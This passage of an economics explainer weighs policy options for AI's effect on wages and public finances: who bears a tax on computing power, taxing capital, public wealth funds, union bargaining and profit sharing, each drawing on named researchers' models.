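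A tax on computing power would raise money for governments, but who pays it depends on competition in the market. Suppose the tax is 10 cents on the computing that replaces each dollar of wages. A lone supplier already charges as much as it can, so it pays the whole tax out of its profit. If many suppliers compete, the tax raises their costs equally and they pass it on to the companies that buy from them. If those companies also compete, they pass it on to their customers, who gain 80 cents instead of 90. A leading supplier with a runner-up also passes on the full tax and keeps its 30 cents, because the runner-up pays the same tax. The market for AI models looks most like this last case, so a computing tax would probably fall mainly on customers.

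Such a tax would also discourage companies from using AI. In Firooz and colleagues' model, the best policy is instead a subsidy worth about 3% of the revenue of companies that adopt AI, because the added productivity outweighs the harm from the higher markups that adoption causes.

A tax on profits would capture the leader's 30 cents more directly. In Bastani and colleagues' model, deficits grow mainly because income shifts from workers to owners, whose capital income is taxed at a lower rate. Raising the general tax rate on capital to match the rate on labor would remove that cause. Bastani and colleagues do not model how much investment this would drive away. For countries that import AI, it also matters where owners pay tax. In the model, taxing foreign-owned capital where it is used, rather than where its owners live, cuts the rise in the deficit from 2.9 points to 0.8.

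Broader ownership changes who receives profits but leaves prices, wages and total profits as they are. Autor and Kausik give the example of Norway, which invests its oil revenue in a public fund. If owners of capital received $75,000 a year per worker, a public fund that owned a fifth of all capital could pay every worker $15,000 a year. In countries that import AI, such a fund could also buy shares in foreign AI suppliers and bring some of their profits back. But Norway had oil to sell, and most governments would have to raise taxes or borrow to buy that much capital. A fund that owned AI suppliers would also earn more when those suppliers faced little competition, which could weaken a government's interest in regulating them.

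Stronger bargaining power for workers moves money from a company's owners to its staff. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer attribute slow wage growth to policy decisions, such as letting unions decline and the minimum wage lose value, and little of it to technology. They therefore think the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position.

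Collective bargaining works where employers have profits to share, as in the table's example of a union that wins 15 of 45 cents. It does less where competition has already passed the gain to customers, or where an AI supplier with few employees has kept it. In Danish pay records, chatbot users' pay rose by almost nothing whether or not collective agreements set it, though the gains from chatbots may not yet have been large enough to bargain over.

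Sharing profits with staff can also widen pay gaps. In Chen and Meng's model, pay differences between companies grow most when AI belongs to particular firms and workers receive a large share of their employer's profits, because only staff at the firms that gain from AI benefit. A higher minimum wage would also reach low-paid workers at other firms, including firms that have gained nothing from AI and would have to raise prices or cut jobs to cover the higher wages.
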